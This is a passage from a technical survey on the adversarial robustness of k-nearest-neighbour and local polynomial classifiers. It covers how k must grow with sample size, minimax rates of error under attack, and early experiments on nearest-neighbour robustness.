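A ball of fixed radius cannot adapt in this way. Suppose small clusters lie on a line at 0, 1 and 11, with labels 1, 0 and 1. A single attack radius must stay below 0.5 to keep the balls around the first two clusters from overlapping. With kappa = 0.9, the regions of those two clusters extend about 0.47 towards each other, while the region of the cluster at 11 extends about 4.7 towards the cluster at 1.

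A learning method is neighbourhood consistent if, for every data distribution and every kappa below 1, its astuteness on these regions approaches the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier as the sample grows. More precisely, for any positive tolerance, the probability that astuteness falls short of that accuracy by more than the tolerance must go to zero.

Neighbourhood consistency does not guarantee astuteness at a given attack radius r. In the earlier example, eta oscillates in waves shorter than r, and the regions are shorter than the waves, so a classifier can be neighbourhood consistent and still have an astuteness of zero at r.

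The regions are also smaller than necessary where the classes touch. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and eta(x) = x, the region of the input 0.3 ends at 0.4, halfway to the opposing part, although the Bayes-optimal classifier predicts 0 all the way to 0.5. This contradicts Theorem 5 in the paper, which states that no classifier with Bayes-optimal accuracy can be robust on strictly larger regions at every input. The rule that changes its label at 0.5 is robust on strictly larger regions at every input except 0.5, which has probability zero. The theorem's argument works for inputs on opposite sides of a gap, because their regions already meet in the middle.

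### Why faster than log n is enough

The k-NN classifier is neighbourhood consistent if k/n tends to zero and k/log n tends to infinity (Corollary 12). The proof resembles the argument for the strict interior, but uses the adaptive regions in place of balls of radius r.

Take an input x with eta(x) above 1/2 and a kappa below 1. Every point in the region of x is closer to x than to the opposing part, and the difference between the two distances is at least some γ > 0 throughout the region. The ball of radius γ/2 around x holds some share p of the data. If the attacker moves x to a point x' at distance s, a share p of the data therefore lies within s + γ/2 of x'. All data within that distance are still at least γ/2 away from the opposing part. If eta is continuous, it exceeds 1/2 there by at least some margin Delta. (The proof uses continuity, although the definition of neighbourhood consistency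 refers to every distribution.)

The values of p and Delta depend on x and may be tiny, but for any ε > 0, one pair of values works for all inputs except a share ε. Since k/n tends to zero, the k voters eventually lie within the nearest share p of the data. By the earlier count of possible votes, the chance that any group made up entirely of such reliable points has a wrong majority is at most about

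n^(d+1) × exp(-2k Delta²).

If k grows faster than log n, this tends to zero for every fixed Delta, however small, so ε can be arbitrarily small.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove a more general theorem that also covers votes with unequal weights. To do so, they count the subsets of training points that can be selected by setting a maximum distance and a minimum weight. The theorem also applies to kernel classifiers, which use the same bandwidth h everywhere, whereas the distance to the k-th neighbour varies from place to place. With Gaussian weights, their sufficient condition requires h to shrink more slowly than 1/√(ln n), which falls only from 0.33 to 0.27 as the number of training points n grows from 10,000 to a million.

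### Why log n is not enough

Theorem 8 shows that k-NN fails when k is at most C ln n, for some constant C, on a distribution where inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and eta(x) = x. The proof shows that the vote is wrong at some point near the decision boundary, and that this point lies in the regions of many inputs.

1. Choose a Delta above zero for which D = -0.5 ln(1 - 4 Delta²) is less than 1/C. For C = 5, Delta = 0.2 works, because D is then 0.087.
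2. Look at the interval from 1/2 - Delta to 1/2 - 3 Delta/4, which runs from 0.30 to 0.35 in this case. The correct prediction there is 0. The interval contains about n Delta/4 training points, and one can divide them into about n Delta/(4k) separate groups of k consecutive points.
3. Each group decides the vote at some point. Halfway between the group's first point and the first training point after the group, these two are equally far away. Slightly to the left of that position, the k nearest neighbours are exactly the members of the group.
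4. Every label in the interval is 1 with probability at least 1/2 - Delta. The probability that at least half of a group's labels are 1 is therefore at least exp(-kD)/√(2k). Since k is at most C ln n, exp(-kD) is at least n^(-CD).
5. The groups have no members in common, so their votes are independent. The expected number of wrong votes is at least of order n^(1 - CD), divided by a power of log n. Because CD is below 1, this number tends to infinity, and for large n at least one wrong vote is almost certain.
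6. Set kappa to 1/2. The region of the input 1/2 - t then runs from 1/2 - 2t to 1/2 - 2t/3. For every t between 7 Delta/8 and Delta, this region contains the whole interval from step 2, including the wrong vote.

The inputs in step 6 make up a share Delta/8 of the data, and the classifier is astute at none of them. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels each one correctly with probability above 1/2, so the astuteness of k-NN stays at least Delta/16 below the Bayes-optimal accuracy. The same argument works for all t between Delta/2 and 9 Delta/8, which covers five times as many inputs. With Delta = 0.2, these inputs lie between 0.275 and 0.4.

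The proof also rules out any k that usually grows faster than log n but keeps returning to a fixed multiple of it, because the failure recurs at those sample sizes. Together with Corollary 12, it shows that k-NN can succeed on every distribution with continuous eta only if k/log n tends to infinity.

### A rule of thumb for k

The same counting gives a rough estimate of the k needed for a noisy sample. This estimate is a rule of thumb derived here, not a theorem, and it does not appear in any of the papers.

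Suppose that the ball within an attacker's reach holds a share m of the data and that eta is constant in it. The ball contains about nm training points, which form about nm/k separate neighbourhoods. Each votes wrongly with a probability of about exp(-kD), where

D = -0.5 ln(4 eta(1 - eta)).

This is the D from the proof, written in terms of eta. The expected number of wrong votes is about (nm/k) × exp(-kD), which is less than 1 if kD exceeds ln(nm/k). If we ignore m and the factor 1/k, k should exceed about ln(n)/D.

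| Wrong labels | D | k for 10,000 training points | k for 1,000,000 training points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.61 | 6 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 18 | 27 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 41 | 62 |
| 30% | 0.087 | 106 | 158 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 451 | 677 |
| 45% | 0.0050 | 1,833 | 2,749 |

The noise level affects the required k far more than the sample size does. A hundredfold increase in data raises k by half, while increasing the noise from 20 to 40 per cent raises it elevenfold. Local density affects the required k only through the logarithm of m. If the attacker's ball holds 1 per cent of 10,000 points instead of all of them, the estimated k at 20 per cent noise falls from 41 to 21.

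The rule's errors partly cancel. With 20 per cent noise and k = 41, exp(-kD) is about 1 in 9,400, while the exact probability of a wrong majority is only about 1 in 120,000. But the rule also leaves out overlapping neighbourhoods, which the attacker can use. On a line, fewer than 10,000 different votes are possible, so the chance of a wrong vote anywhere with k = 41 is at most about 8 per cent.

In higher dimensions, more groups of points can be the k nearest neighbours of some query. Counting the regions into which bisectors between pairs of points divide the plane gives a k of 177 for 10,000 points, 20 per cent noise and a 1 per cent chance of failure. In d dimensions, with a large number of points n and a constant noise level, the k needed to prevent wrong votes lies between about ln(n)/D and (d + 1) × ln(n)/D. The upper end comes from counting the n^(d+1) subsets of points that balls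 can enclose.

### Noise near 1/2 makes the difference

When eta is close to 1/2, D is about 2(eta − 1/2)². An input with eta = 1/2 + Delta therefore needs roughly ln(n)/(2 Delta²) neighbours for a reliable vote. If k is C ln n, the vote is reliable only where Delta is above about 1/√(2C). A larger C narrows the unreliable band around 1/2 but never removes it, because a continuous eta that crosses 1/2 takes values arbitrarily close to 1/2.

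If eta stays away from 1/2, setting k to a large enough multiple of log n is sufficient. On the 70/30 data, D is 0.087 everywhere, so for one-dimensional inputs the multiple must exceed 1/0.087, or about 11.5. With k = 5 ln n, wrong votes accumulate near every input as the sample grows, and astuteness tends to zero. With k = 20 ln n, the chance of a wrong vote anywhere falls as n increases. At 10,000 training points, k is about 185 and that chance is at most about 1 in 1,000. The same applies if eta jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 at a class boundary, except in a shrinking zone around the jump, where the neighbours come from both sides.

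For eta(x) = x, one can calculate exactly what a multiple of log n achieves in the limit. With k = C ln n, wrong votes occur in every small interval within a distance s of 1/2 and disappear beyond it, where

s = 0.5 × √(1 - exp(-2/C)).

An attacker with radius r then succeeds against all inputs within r + s of 1/2, compared with those within r of 1/2 for the Bayes-optimal classifier. The last column below gives the limiting astuteness for r = 0.1, at which the Bayes-optimal classifier's astuteness is 0.64.

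| C | k at n = 1,000,000 | s | Limiting astuteness at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.465 | 0 |
| 10 | 138 | 0.213 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1,382 | 0.070 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 13,816 | 0.022 | 0.61 |

Classifiers that are not neighbourhood consistent can therefore lose very different amounts of astuteness. A fixed k eventually loses all its astuteness on this distribution, while k = 100 ln n loses 9 percentage points compared with the Bayes-optimal classifier.

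Conversely, a k that satisfies Corollary 12 can perform badly at any realistic sample size, because the threshold only describes what happens in the limit. For example, k = (ln n)² grows faster than log n, but at a million training points it is only 191, and the band in which the rule of thumb predicts wrong votes extends 0.18 to either side of 1/2. Reducing this to 0.05 would take about 10^87 training points. With k = √n, the band extends only about 0.08 at a million points.

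### Where the square root of n came from

As noted earlier, the proof of the 2018 guarantee supports a k of order d log n/Delta², although the theorem requires √(dn log n)/Delta. The smaller k follows from Lemma A.5 of Wang and colleagues, which covers all balls at once. It bounds the difference between the share of training points that lie in a ball and have label 1 and the expected value of that share. The difference is at most

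2β² + 2β × √(share),

where β is of order √(d log n / n).

This bound is relative, because the permitted error shrinks with the ball's share of the data. The main term for a ball with 1 per cent of the data is a tenth as large as for a ball with all of it. For the ball containing the k nearest neighbours of an input in the strict interior, the error is of order β × √(k/n), while the expected share of correct labels exceeds half of k/n by about Delta × k/n. This surplus exceeds the error once k is of order nβ²/Delta², which is d log n/Delta².

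An absolute bound, with an error of order β for both small and large balls, would have given the stated √(dn log n)/Delta. The paper's better bound therefore did not improve its result.

The next table compares the conditions for data in the plane with Delta = 0.1, which corresponds to 40 per cent wrong labels. The two columns for the 2018 proof leave out constants and the term for the chance of failure. The direct count includes all constants and allows a 1 per cent chance of failure.

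| Training points | 2018 condition as stated | 2018 condition corrected | Direct count of votes | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,290 | 1,840 | 1,970 | 451 |
| 1 million | 52,600 | 2,760 | 2,890 | 677 |
| 100 million | 607,000 | 3,680 | 3,810 | 902 |

The correction only halves the requirement at 10,000 points, but reduces it by a factor of 165 at 100 million. The constants are still too large for small training sets to meet either condition. If we count only the terms whose constants Wang and colleagues state, and set δ = 0.01, there must be about 75,000 training points before any k up to n meets the corrected condition, and more than 300,000 for the original.

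A smaller k also shrinks the balls in the definition of the strict interior, so the guarantee covers more inputs. On the line with eta(x) = x and r = 0.1, again ignoring constants, the best k for 10,000 training points falls from about 2,460 to 970, and the covered share rises from 31 to 51 per cent. With a million points, the covered share rises from 63 to 73 per cent, against a limit of 80 per cent.

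The corrected theorem also agrees with Corollary 12. The strict interiors approach the full region where the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust only if Delta and k/n tend to zero. If Delta tends to zero and k is at least of order d log n/Delta², then k grows faster than log n.

### The condition was known in regression

The same condition on k had appeared in statistics four decades earlier. In *The Strong Uniform Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Density Estimates*, Devroye and Wagner (1977) estimated a probability density at each point from the volume of the smallest ball centred there that contains k training points. They proved that the largest error over all points tends to zero if the density is uniformly continuous, k/n tends to zero and k/log n tends to infinity. Wang and colleagues cite this paper, but not in connection with the growth of k.

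Classification is closer to regression, because the share of 1s among the neighbours estimates eta. Devroye (1978), in *The Uniform Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimators*, proved the corresponding result for k-NN averages. He wanted to find the minimum of an unknown function from noisy measurements, which also requires an estimate that is accurate everywhere. Under the same two conditions on k, the largest error tends to zero with probability one if the function is continuous, the inputs lie in a bounded region and the noise is bounded, as it is for labels of 0 and 1.

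This covers most of Corollary 12, because an accurate estimate of eta gives the Bayes-optimal label wherever eta is far enough from 1/2. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri extend the result to points between the classes, where no data occur but an attacker can move an input. They also prove that slower growth of k fails.

Devroye also bounds the probability that the largest error exceeds ε. The bound has one term that falls exponentially with n and another proportional to n^(2d) × exp(-ck), where c depends on ε and the distribution. For a fixed ε, the bound tends to zero if k is a large enough multiple of log n, which matches the case where eta stays away from 1/2.

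Bounded labels are important here. If the noise occasionally takes extreme values, so that only its moments up to some order t are finite, Devroye's condition is that k^(t-1)/n^(2d) tends to infinity, with t above 2d + 1, so k has to grow like a power of n.

Another estimate in the same paper avoids the dependence on dimension. It computes and stores the k-NN average at every training point, then gives each new input the stored value of its nearest training point. An attacker can therefore choose between only n values in any dimension, compared with up to about n^(2d) different averages for ordinary k-NN. For classification with 10,000 training points, Delta = 0.1 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, 691 neighbours are enough in any dimension, whereas the direct count for ordinary k-NN requires 1,970 in two dimensions. However, the voters surround the nearest training point rather than the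 attacked input, so they may lie further from that input, and the guarantee still requires all of them to come from the right side of the boundary.

The noise term in Jiang's finite-sample theorem is 2σ × √((d log n + log(2/δ))/k), where σ measures the size of the noise and can be set to 1/2 for labels of 0 and 1. To keep this term below Delta, k must be at least (d log n + log(2/δ))/Delta², which is the same order as the corrected 2018 condition. For 10,000 points in the plane, with Delta = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this minimum is about 2,370 neighbours.

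However, the theorem does not apply to this sample, because it also requires k to be at least 256 × d × log²(4/δ) × log n, which is about 169,000. Jiang assumes that the noise has the same distribution everywhere, while the noise in a label depends on eta(x). The averaging argument still works for labels because it requires only independent and bounded noise, so the result still supports the order of growth.

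A recent result contains the same √n factor as the 2018 condition. Bengono Mintogo, Nkou and Nkiet (2025), in *Rates of strong uniform consistency for the k-nearest neighbors kernel estimators*, study averages that give closer points more weight, with the bandwidth set by the distance to the k-th neighbour. For density estimation, the random-variation term in their bound is of order √(n log n)/k, which becomes small only if k grows faster than √(n log n). For regression, this term also includes a factor for the size of the observed values.

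This is an upper bound on the error, so it does not show that so many neighbours are necessary. The √n again appears to come from a loose step in the proof. Bengono Mintogo and colleagues bound the variance of each training point's contribution by the square of the largest possible contribution, as if all n points had full weight. But only about k of them lie close enough to contribute much, so the variance is only about k/n of that bound. Random variation at a single point is then of order 1/√k, and covering all points at once adds only a factor of about √(log n).

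## How fast error under attack can fall with more data

The log n threshold separates choices of k that eventually succeed from those that eventually fail, but it doesn't give the rate, which describes how quickly the error under attack falls as the sample grows and how much of it remains for a given attack radius. No rate can hold for every distribution, so theorems that prove one restrict the distributions they cover.

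### Smoothness, margin and density

The smoothness exponent beta limits how fast eta can change. For beta up to 1, eta changes by at most a constant times s^beta over a distance s, so beta = 1 means eta has bounded slope. Values above 1 also restrict eta's derivatives. With beta = 2, for example, the slope can change only at a bounded rate.

The margin exponent alpha limits how many inputs have eta close to 1/2. The share with eta within t of 1/2 must be at most a constant times t^alpha. On the line with eta(x) = x, this share is 2t, so alpha is 1. If eta moved away from 1/2 more slowly, in proportion to the square of the distance from the boundary, the share would be of order √t and alpha would be 1/2.

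The third assumption is that the inputs fill a cube of side 1 and that their density stays between two positive constants. This gives every neighbourhood enough training points, but it excludes gaps between classes and regions where the density falls to zero.

Alpha and beta also constrain each other. If eta crosses 1/2 inside the cube and beta is at most 1, eta stays within t of 1/2 in a layer at least of order t^(1/beta) thick. The margin condition allows such a layer only if alpha × beta is at most 1. If the product were larger, eta could not cross 1/2 inside the cube, and a constant classifier would be optimal and immune to attack.

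Statisticians compare methods over such a class of distributions by their worst-case excess error, which is the largest expected excess error a method has on any distribution in the class. The minimax rate is the fastest rate at which any method can reduce this error as the sample grows. The rate leaves out constant factors, so a method attains it if its worst-case excess error stays within a fixed factor of the best possible.

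Without an attack, the minimax rate for the excess over the Bayes error is

n^(-beta(1 + alpha)/(2 beta + d)),

as Audibert and Tsybakov showed in 2007. With alpha = beta = 1, this is n^(-1/2) in the plane, so a hundred times as much data reduces the excess error tenfold. In ten dimensions, the same reduction takes a million times as much data.

### Attacks chosen without the training set

Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, study test inputs moved a distance r in a random direction. They also study an attack that moves each input to the point within r where eta most favours the other label. This attacker knows eta but does not use the training set. In both cases, they measure the error of k-NN on the perturbed inputs minus the Bayes error on the unperturbed inputs.

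If eta is very smooth near the boundary and crosses 1/2 with a non-zero slope, this excess error under random moves has three main terms:

- a bias term of order (k/n)^(4/d), because the neighbours lie some distance away;
- a variance term of order 1/k, because their labels are random;
- a perturbation term of order r².

The perturbation term does not contain k, so for small r the best k is n^(4/(d + 4)), which balances the first two terms, just as it would without a perturbation. Once r exceeds n^(-2/(d + 4)), the perturbation term dominates and any k between 1/r² and n r^(d/2) gives the same rate. This range widens as r grows, so the choice of k matters less under a stronger perturbation. For 10,000 training points in the plane, ignoring constants, the perturbation term dominates above r = 0.046, and at r = 0.1 the range runs from 100 to 1,000 neighbours.

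The deliberate attack gives a term of the same order as the random one, and Xing and colleagues say the two differ only in their constants. But their formulas imply that the deliberate attack's constant is 2d times as large in d dimensions, which is a factor of 4 in the plane and 200 in 100 dimensions. The random attack is weaker because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly parallel to the boundary, and half of the time it leads away from the boundary.

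Under the general smoothness and margin conditions, with beta up to 1, the rate for both kinds of perturbation is the larger of

n^(-beta(1 + alpha)/(2 beta + d)) and r^(beta(1 + alpha)).

According to the paper, k-NN attains this rate and no other method can improve on it. The proof shows that the usual k of order n^(2 beta/(2 beta + d)) is good enough at every r, although the theorem uses a smaller k when r is large. For 10,000 points in the plane and alpha = beta = 1, the theorem's k is 100 up to r = 0.1 and about 63 at r = 0.2.

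In the abstract of the conference version, Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) claim only that k-NN "heuristically matches" the minimax rate under random perturbation. The 2020 version also wrongly presents the three-term formula as the case beta = 2 and alpha = 1 of the general rate. The dependence on n matches, but the general rate would give a perturbation term of r^4 instead of r². The r² is correct, because when eta has a non-zero slope at the boundary, a move of length r can change eta by an amount of order r, however smooth eta is.

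These rates are mild for two reasons. First, an attacker who ignores the training set cannot look for its wrong labels. On the 70/30 data, 1-NN keeps its accuracy of 58 per cent under such attacks at every r, although its astuteness tends to zero. Second, the attacker has to choose the move without knowing the test example's label. Near the boundary, both labels are about equally likely, so changing the prediction there hardly changes the chance of an error. An attacker who knows the label can cause an error whenever both predictions are within reach.

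On the line with eta(x) = x and at r = 0.1, the Bayes-optimal classifier has an excess error of 0.01 under random moves, 0.02 under the attack that knows only eta, and 0.11 under the worst-case attack. The last figure is the difference between its accuracy of 0.75 and its astuteness of 0.64.

Xing and colleagues also use their formula to find how much accuracy is lost by storing votes in advance. Devroye's estimate with stored k-NN averages gives each query the label k-NN would give its nearest training point, which is typically about n^(-1/d) away. This distance adds a term of order n^(-2/d) to the excess error. Above four dimensions, that term exceeds the usual n^(-4/(d + 4)). In ten dimensions, the excess error then falls like n^(-0.20) instead of n^(-0.29), so limiting the attacker to n stored votes reduces accuracy.

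### The worst-case attack

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, derive the rate for an attacker who may use both the training set and the true label. They measure adversarial excess risk, the error rate under the worst perturbation within r minus the Bayes error without attack. Equivalently, it is the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier minus the astuteness of the classifier being evaluated.

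For every classifier and every distribution, the adversarial excess risk is at most the sum of two simpler quantities and at least half that sum. The first is the ordinary excess risk, which is the classifier's error without attack minus the Bayes error. The second is the boundary susceptibility probability, which is the chance that a random input has a point within distance r that the classifier labels differently.

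The proof goes input by input. If the classifier gives the same label to everything within distance r of an input, the attack changes nothing, so only the ordinary excess remains. If both labels occur within that distance, the attacker can always cause an error. The Bayes-optimal classifier errs there with probability at most 1/2 when not attacked, so the excess at that input is between 1/2 and 1. On the line with eta(x) = x and r = 0.1, the Bayes-optimal classifier has an ordinary excess risk of 0 and a susceptibility of 0.2. Its adversarial excess risk is 0.11, which lies between 0.1 and 0.2 as the theorem requires.

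### Erase a pocket or expose its edge

Suppose that eta is slightly above 1/2 except in a pocket of width h, where it dips slightly below. Smoothness limits the depth of the dip to about h^beta. If a classifier predicts 1 everywhere, it loses ordinary accuracy of order h × h^beta, or h^(beta + 1). If it predicts 0 inside the pocket and 1 outside, every input within r of the pocket's edge is susceptible, and the loss is of order r.

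Erasing adds less error when h is below about r^(1/(beta + 1)). Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any classifier, each pocket adds at least a constant times the smaller of the two errors. Erasing was clearly better in the earlier example of a pocket of width 0.001, where a constant rule was more astute than the Bayes-optimal classifier at r = 0.1.

The margin condition limits how many pockets there can be. In pockets of width h, eta is within about h^beta of 1/2, so together they can hold at most a share of order h^(alpha beta) of the inputs. That allows about h^(alpha beta - 1) pockets (in more than one dimension, these are slabs across the whole cube). At the width where erasing and keeping cost the same, each pocket costs about r, and the total is of order

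r^(beta(1 + alpha)/(beta + 1)).

For instance, with beta = 1, alpha = 1/2 and r = 0.0001, the break-even width is 0.01. About ten pockets of that width fit, and together they add about 0.001 to the error under attack, ten times as much as a single boundary does.

This total applies when alpha × beta is below 1, because narrower pockets can then be more numerous. When the product is above 1, which requires beta above 1, narrow pockets are too rare to matter, and one ordinary crossing of 1/2 determines the total, which is of order r. When the product is exactly 1, the total is also of order r if beta is at most 1, but if beta is above 1, pockets of many widths each contribute about r and the total is of order r log(e/r).

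The minimax rate for the worst-case attack is the sum of this attack term and the usual n^(-beta(1 + alpha)/(2 beta + d)). Zhang and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds. They also allow eta to be smoother in some directions than in others, and the least smooth direction then determines the attack term. The table compares the attack terms at r = 0.01, ignoring constants.

| beta | alpha | Attack chosen without the training set | Worst-case attack |
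|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

More data reduces only the sampling term, which contains n. The attack term would remain even if the distribution were known exactly, because the lower bound for pockets applies to every classifier. For beta up to 1, the two terms are equal at a radius of about n^(-(beta + 1)/(2 beta + d)). With 10,000 points in the plane and beta = 1, this radius is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for attacks that ignore the training set. At r = 0.05 and alpha = 1, the attack term is about 0.05 and the sampling term only 0.01, so a larger sample would help little.

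### How wide the neighbourhood should be

The classifier that attains the worst-case rate is a local polynomial method. It divides the cube into cells of width h, fits a polynomial to the labels in each cell by least squares, and predicts 1 wherever the polynomial is at least 1/2. The width h is its bandwidth, and Zhang and colleagues set it to the order of the larger of

n^(-1/(2 beta + d)) and r^(1/(beta + 1)).

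The first is the usual choice for accuracy. The second is the break-even width from the previous argument, because a fit over cells of this size smooths away most pockets that cause less error when erased than when kept.

Regression needs less smoothing under attack than classification does. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) attains the minimax rate for average errors under attack with a bandwidth of order n^(-1/(2 beta + d)) or r, whichever is larger. With 10,000 points in the plane, beta = 1 and r = 0.05, the attack leaves the regression bandwidth at 0.1 but raises the classification bandwidth from 0.1 to 0.22.

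The difference between regression and classification comes from how much a small dip in the true function can affect a prediction. In regression, an attacker who moves an input into a shallow dip changes the true value by no more than the dip's depth. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, show that the minimax rate for the largest error over all inputs is the usual rate plus the largest change in the true function within the attacker's reach. If the function is known, the best prediction under attack is halfway between its highest and lowest values within reach. A classifier has no halfway label to predict, so even the shallowest dip can change the answer completely.

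### What this suggests for k

The bandwidth theorem concerns local polynomials, but it translates roughly to k-NN. If the data are spread evenly, a neighbourhood of width h contains about n h^d training points, so a k-NN vote with k = n h^d averages over a similar region. This heuristic gives a k of about n^(2 beta/(2 beta + d)) for accuracy and n r^(d/(beta + 1)) for robustness, and the larger applies. In two dimensions with beta = 1, these are √n and n r.

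| Training points | k for accuracy alone | k for attacks of r = 0.01 | k for attacks of r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

These numbers ignore constants, so only their growth is informative, and they all grow much faster than log n. For a fixed attack radius, k eventually becomes a constant share of the data, 5 per cent in the last column. Neighbourhood consistency instead requires k/n to tend to zero, because its definition has no fixed attack radius and aims for the full accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier.

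A larger k is not always necessary. If alpha = beta = 1, as on the line with eta(x) = x, the attack term is of order r with either the usual bandwidth or the wider one, provided r does not exceed the usual bandwidth. In the plane with 10,000 points and r = 0.05, the bounds then have the same order at k = 100 and k = 500. The extra smoothing helps when alpha × beta is below 1, since eta may then cross 1/2 in many small regions.

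A large k can also do harm where the assumptions fail. In the theory, outvoting the points in a small region adds little error, because a smooth eta cannot fall far there. A thin class whose labels are certain breaks this assumption. With k set to 5 per cent of the data, the classifier would never predict such a class if it held less than 2.5 per cent of the data.

When density is uneven, no single k gives the same bandwidth everywhere. The k that gives the attack bandwidth is proportional to the local density f. For r = 0.05 and 10,000 points in the plane, it is about 800 where f = 1.6 and 50 where f = 0.1. The k for accuracy alone is proportional to √f in this case, so the same sixteenfold difference in density changes it only fourfold.

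The theorem requires the density to stay above a positive minimum, so it does not cover regions where the density falls to zero. The constants in its bound grow without limit as that minimum approaches zero.

### What carries over to k-NN

The lower bounds hold for every classifier, so k-NN cannot beat the worst-case rate with any choice of k. They do not show whether k-NN can attain that rate. Peng and Yang point out that the robustness results of Wang and colleagues and of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri do not establish optimal rates.

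The proof for local polynomials relies on the fact that a polynomial of fixed degree can cross 1/2 only a few times along a line through a cell (only once if the polynomial is linear). This limits the number of edges near which inputs are susceptible. k-NN lacks this property because its vote changes by one neighbour at a time as the input moves. With k = 101 and inputs on a line, about a hundred neighbours are replaced over the width of one neighbourhood, and near the boundary the majority may change many times over that distance.

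One can still derive a weaker guarantee for k-NN from the earlier results on uniform convergence. Suppose that the share of 1s among the neighbours is within e of eta at every input. If both predictions occur within r of x, then eta must come within e of 1/2 somewhere in reach. For beta up to 1, smoothness implies that eta(x) itself is within e plus a constant times r^beta of 1/2. By the margin condition, the susceptibility is then at most of order

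(e + r^beta)^alpha.

With alpha = beta = 1, this is e + r, so the attack term r has the right order but the sampling term e does not. In the plane, the best k makes e of order (log n/n)^(1/4), which is about 0.17 for 10,000 points, whereas the minimax sampling term is 0.01.

Part of this gap probably reflects how k-NN really behaves. On the line with eta(x) = x, a million training points and k = 1,001, the share of 1s in a vote near the boundary has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so wrong votes occur at scattered places up to roughly 0.03 from the boundary. They add only about 0.00025 to the ordinary error, but each one makes every input within r of it vulnerable. For such small attacks, k-NN may therefore need more smoothing than the translation from local polynomials suggests.

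One upper bound of Zhang and colleagues does apply to k-NN directly. It concerns choosing among N classifiers by their error under attack on examples held back from training, and the candidates can be k-NN classifiers with different values of k. With m examples held back, the expected adversarial excess risk of the chosen classifier is at most twice the expected value for the best candidate, plus a term of order

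(log(2N)/m)^((1 + alpha)/(2 + alpha)).

For 100 values of k, 1,000 held-back examples and alpha = 1, the extra term is about 0.03 before constants. This result does not require knowing beta or a lower limit on the density, but it does require the exact error under attack at each held-back example. If an ordinary attack misses damaging points, the selection may favour a k that merely makes attacks harder to find.

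### When no single choice attains both rates

The widest bandwidth that preserves the best ordinary rate can be narrower than the one that works best against attacks. Zhang and colleagues quantify this tradeoff for beta up to 1 and alpha × beta below 1. They cap a method's ordinary excess risk on every distribution in the class, then find the lowest possible rate for its adversarial excess risk.

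The same pocket argument explains the result. A bandwidth h leads to an ordinary excess risk of about h^(beta(1 + alpha)), because the classifier may erase pockets up to that width. It may keep about h^(alpha beta - 1) wider pockets, each of which adds r to the error under attack. A larger budget for ordinary excess risk allows a wider h, which leaves fewer exposed edges, but there is no further benefit once h reaches the break-even width r^(1/(beta + 1)). If the budget keeps h below r, the susceptible zones around neighbouring pockets merge, and the error added by the attack stays at about r^(alpha beta).

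In the paper's example, d = 1, beta = 1, alpha = 1/2 and r = n^(-1/2). The best rate under attack is n^(-3/8), but a method that also keeps the best ordinary rate, n^(-1/2), can do no better than n^(-1/3) under attack. The bandwidth should be n^(-1/4) for robustness and n^(-1/3) for accuracy. With a million training points, a heuristic conversion from bandwidth to k gives about 32,000 neighbours for robustness and 10,000 for accuracy. Choosing the larger k raises the order of the ordinary excess risk from 0.001 to 0.006.

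Both error rates under attack still tend to zero, and their ratio, n^(1/24), grows slowly. It is about 1.8 at a million training points and would reach 10 only at 10^24. The gap between the two methods is larger for stronger attacks. With a million points and r = 0.01, the accuracy-optimal method has an adversarial excess risk of order 0.1, compared with 0.03 for the best method under attack.

These are worst cases over a class of distributions, and a particular distribution may show no conflict. For example, when eta(x) = x, there are no pockets to erase, so the local polynomial method with its usual bandwidth attains both rates as long as r is no larger than that bandwidth.

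## What experiments show about k, sample size and density

The theory describes a plain k-NN vote in which k grows with the sample size, but few experiments have tested such a vote. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) counted only four works that directly studied k-NN under attack. Of the experiments in the table below, only the one in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) compares several values of k, and it keeps the training set fixed. None varies k and n together, so none tests the log n threshold directly.

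| Experiment | Classifiers | k | Training points | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2018 | 1-NN and modified 1-NN | 1 | 500 or 2,000, depending on the dataset | differs between datasets |
| Sitawarin and Wagner | k-NN | 1, 3, 5 | 2,000 | very little |
| Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri | kernel classifiers | none | increasing | 20 per cent |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulated data | modified 1-NN, pruned k-NN and others | not varied | 200, 400, 600 | about 21 per cent |
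| Zhang and colleagues, breast cancer | the same | not varied | about 455 | unknown |

The closest thing to a direct test of the collapse is the regression simulation by Peng and Yang described earlier.

### Dense and sparse data in the 2018 tests

Wang and colleagues wanted to know how their modified 1-NN performs when the training set is large or small relative to the number of dimensions. They did not change the size of any one training set, but compared three datasets:

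- Halfmoon, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane, with 2,000 training points, or 1,000 per dimension;
- Abalone, with 500 training points and 7 measurements, or about 71 points per dimension;
- MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, with 2,000 training points and 784 pixels, or fewer than 3 points per dimension.

The experiments compared the modified 1-NN with plain 1-NN and with two forms of adversarial training. For 1-NN, adversarial training means adding attacked copies of the training points, with their original labels, to the training set. One form used copies generated by the attack under test, and the other used copies generated by several attacks.

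The strongest attack in these tests, called the direct attack, moves a test input a distance r towards the nearest training point with a different label. (The printed formula has the sign reversed and would move the input away from that point.) The other attacks compute a perturbation for a substitute classifier whose output changes smoothly, then try it on the nearest-neighbour classifier. In some of these, the attacker did not know the training set and had to train the substitute on the nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions.

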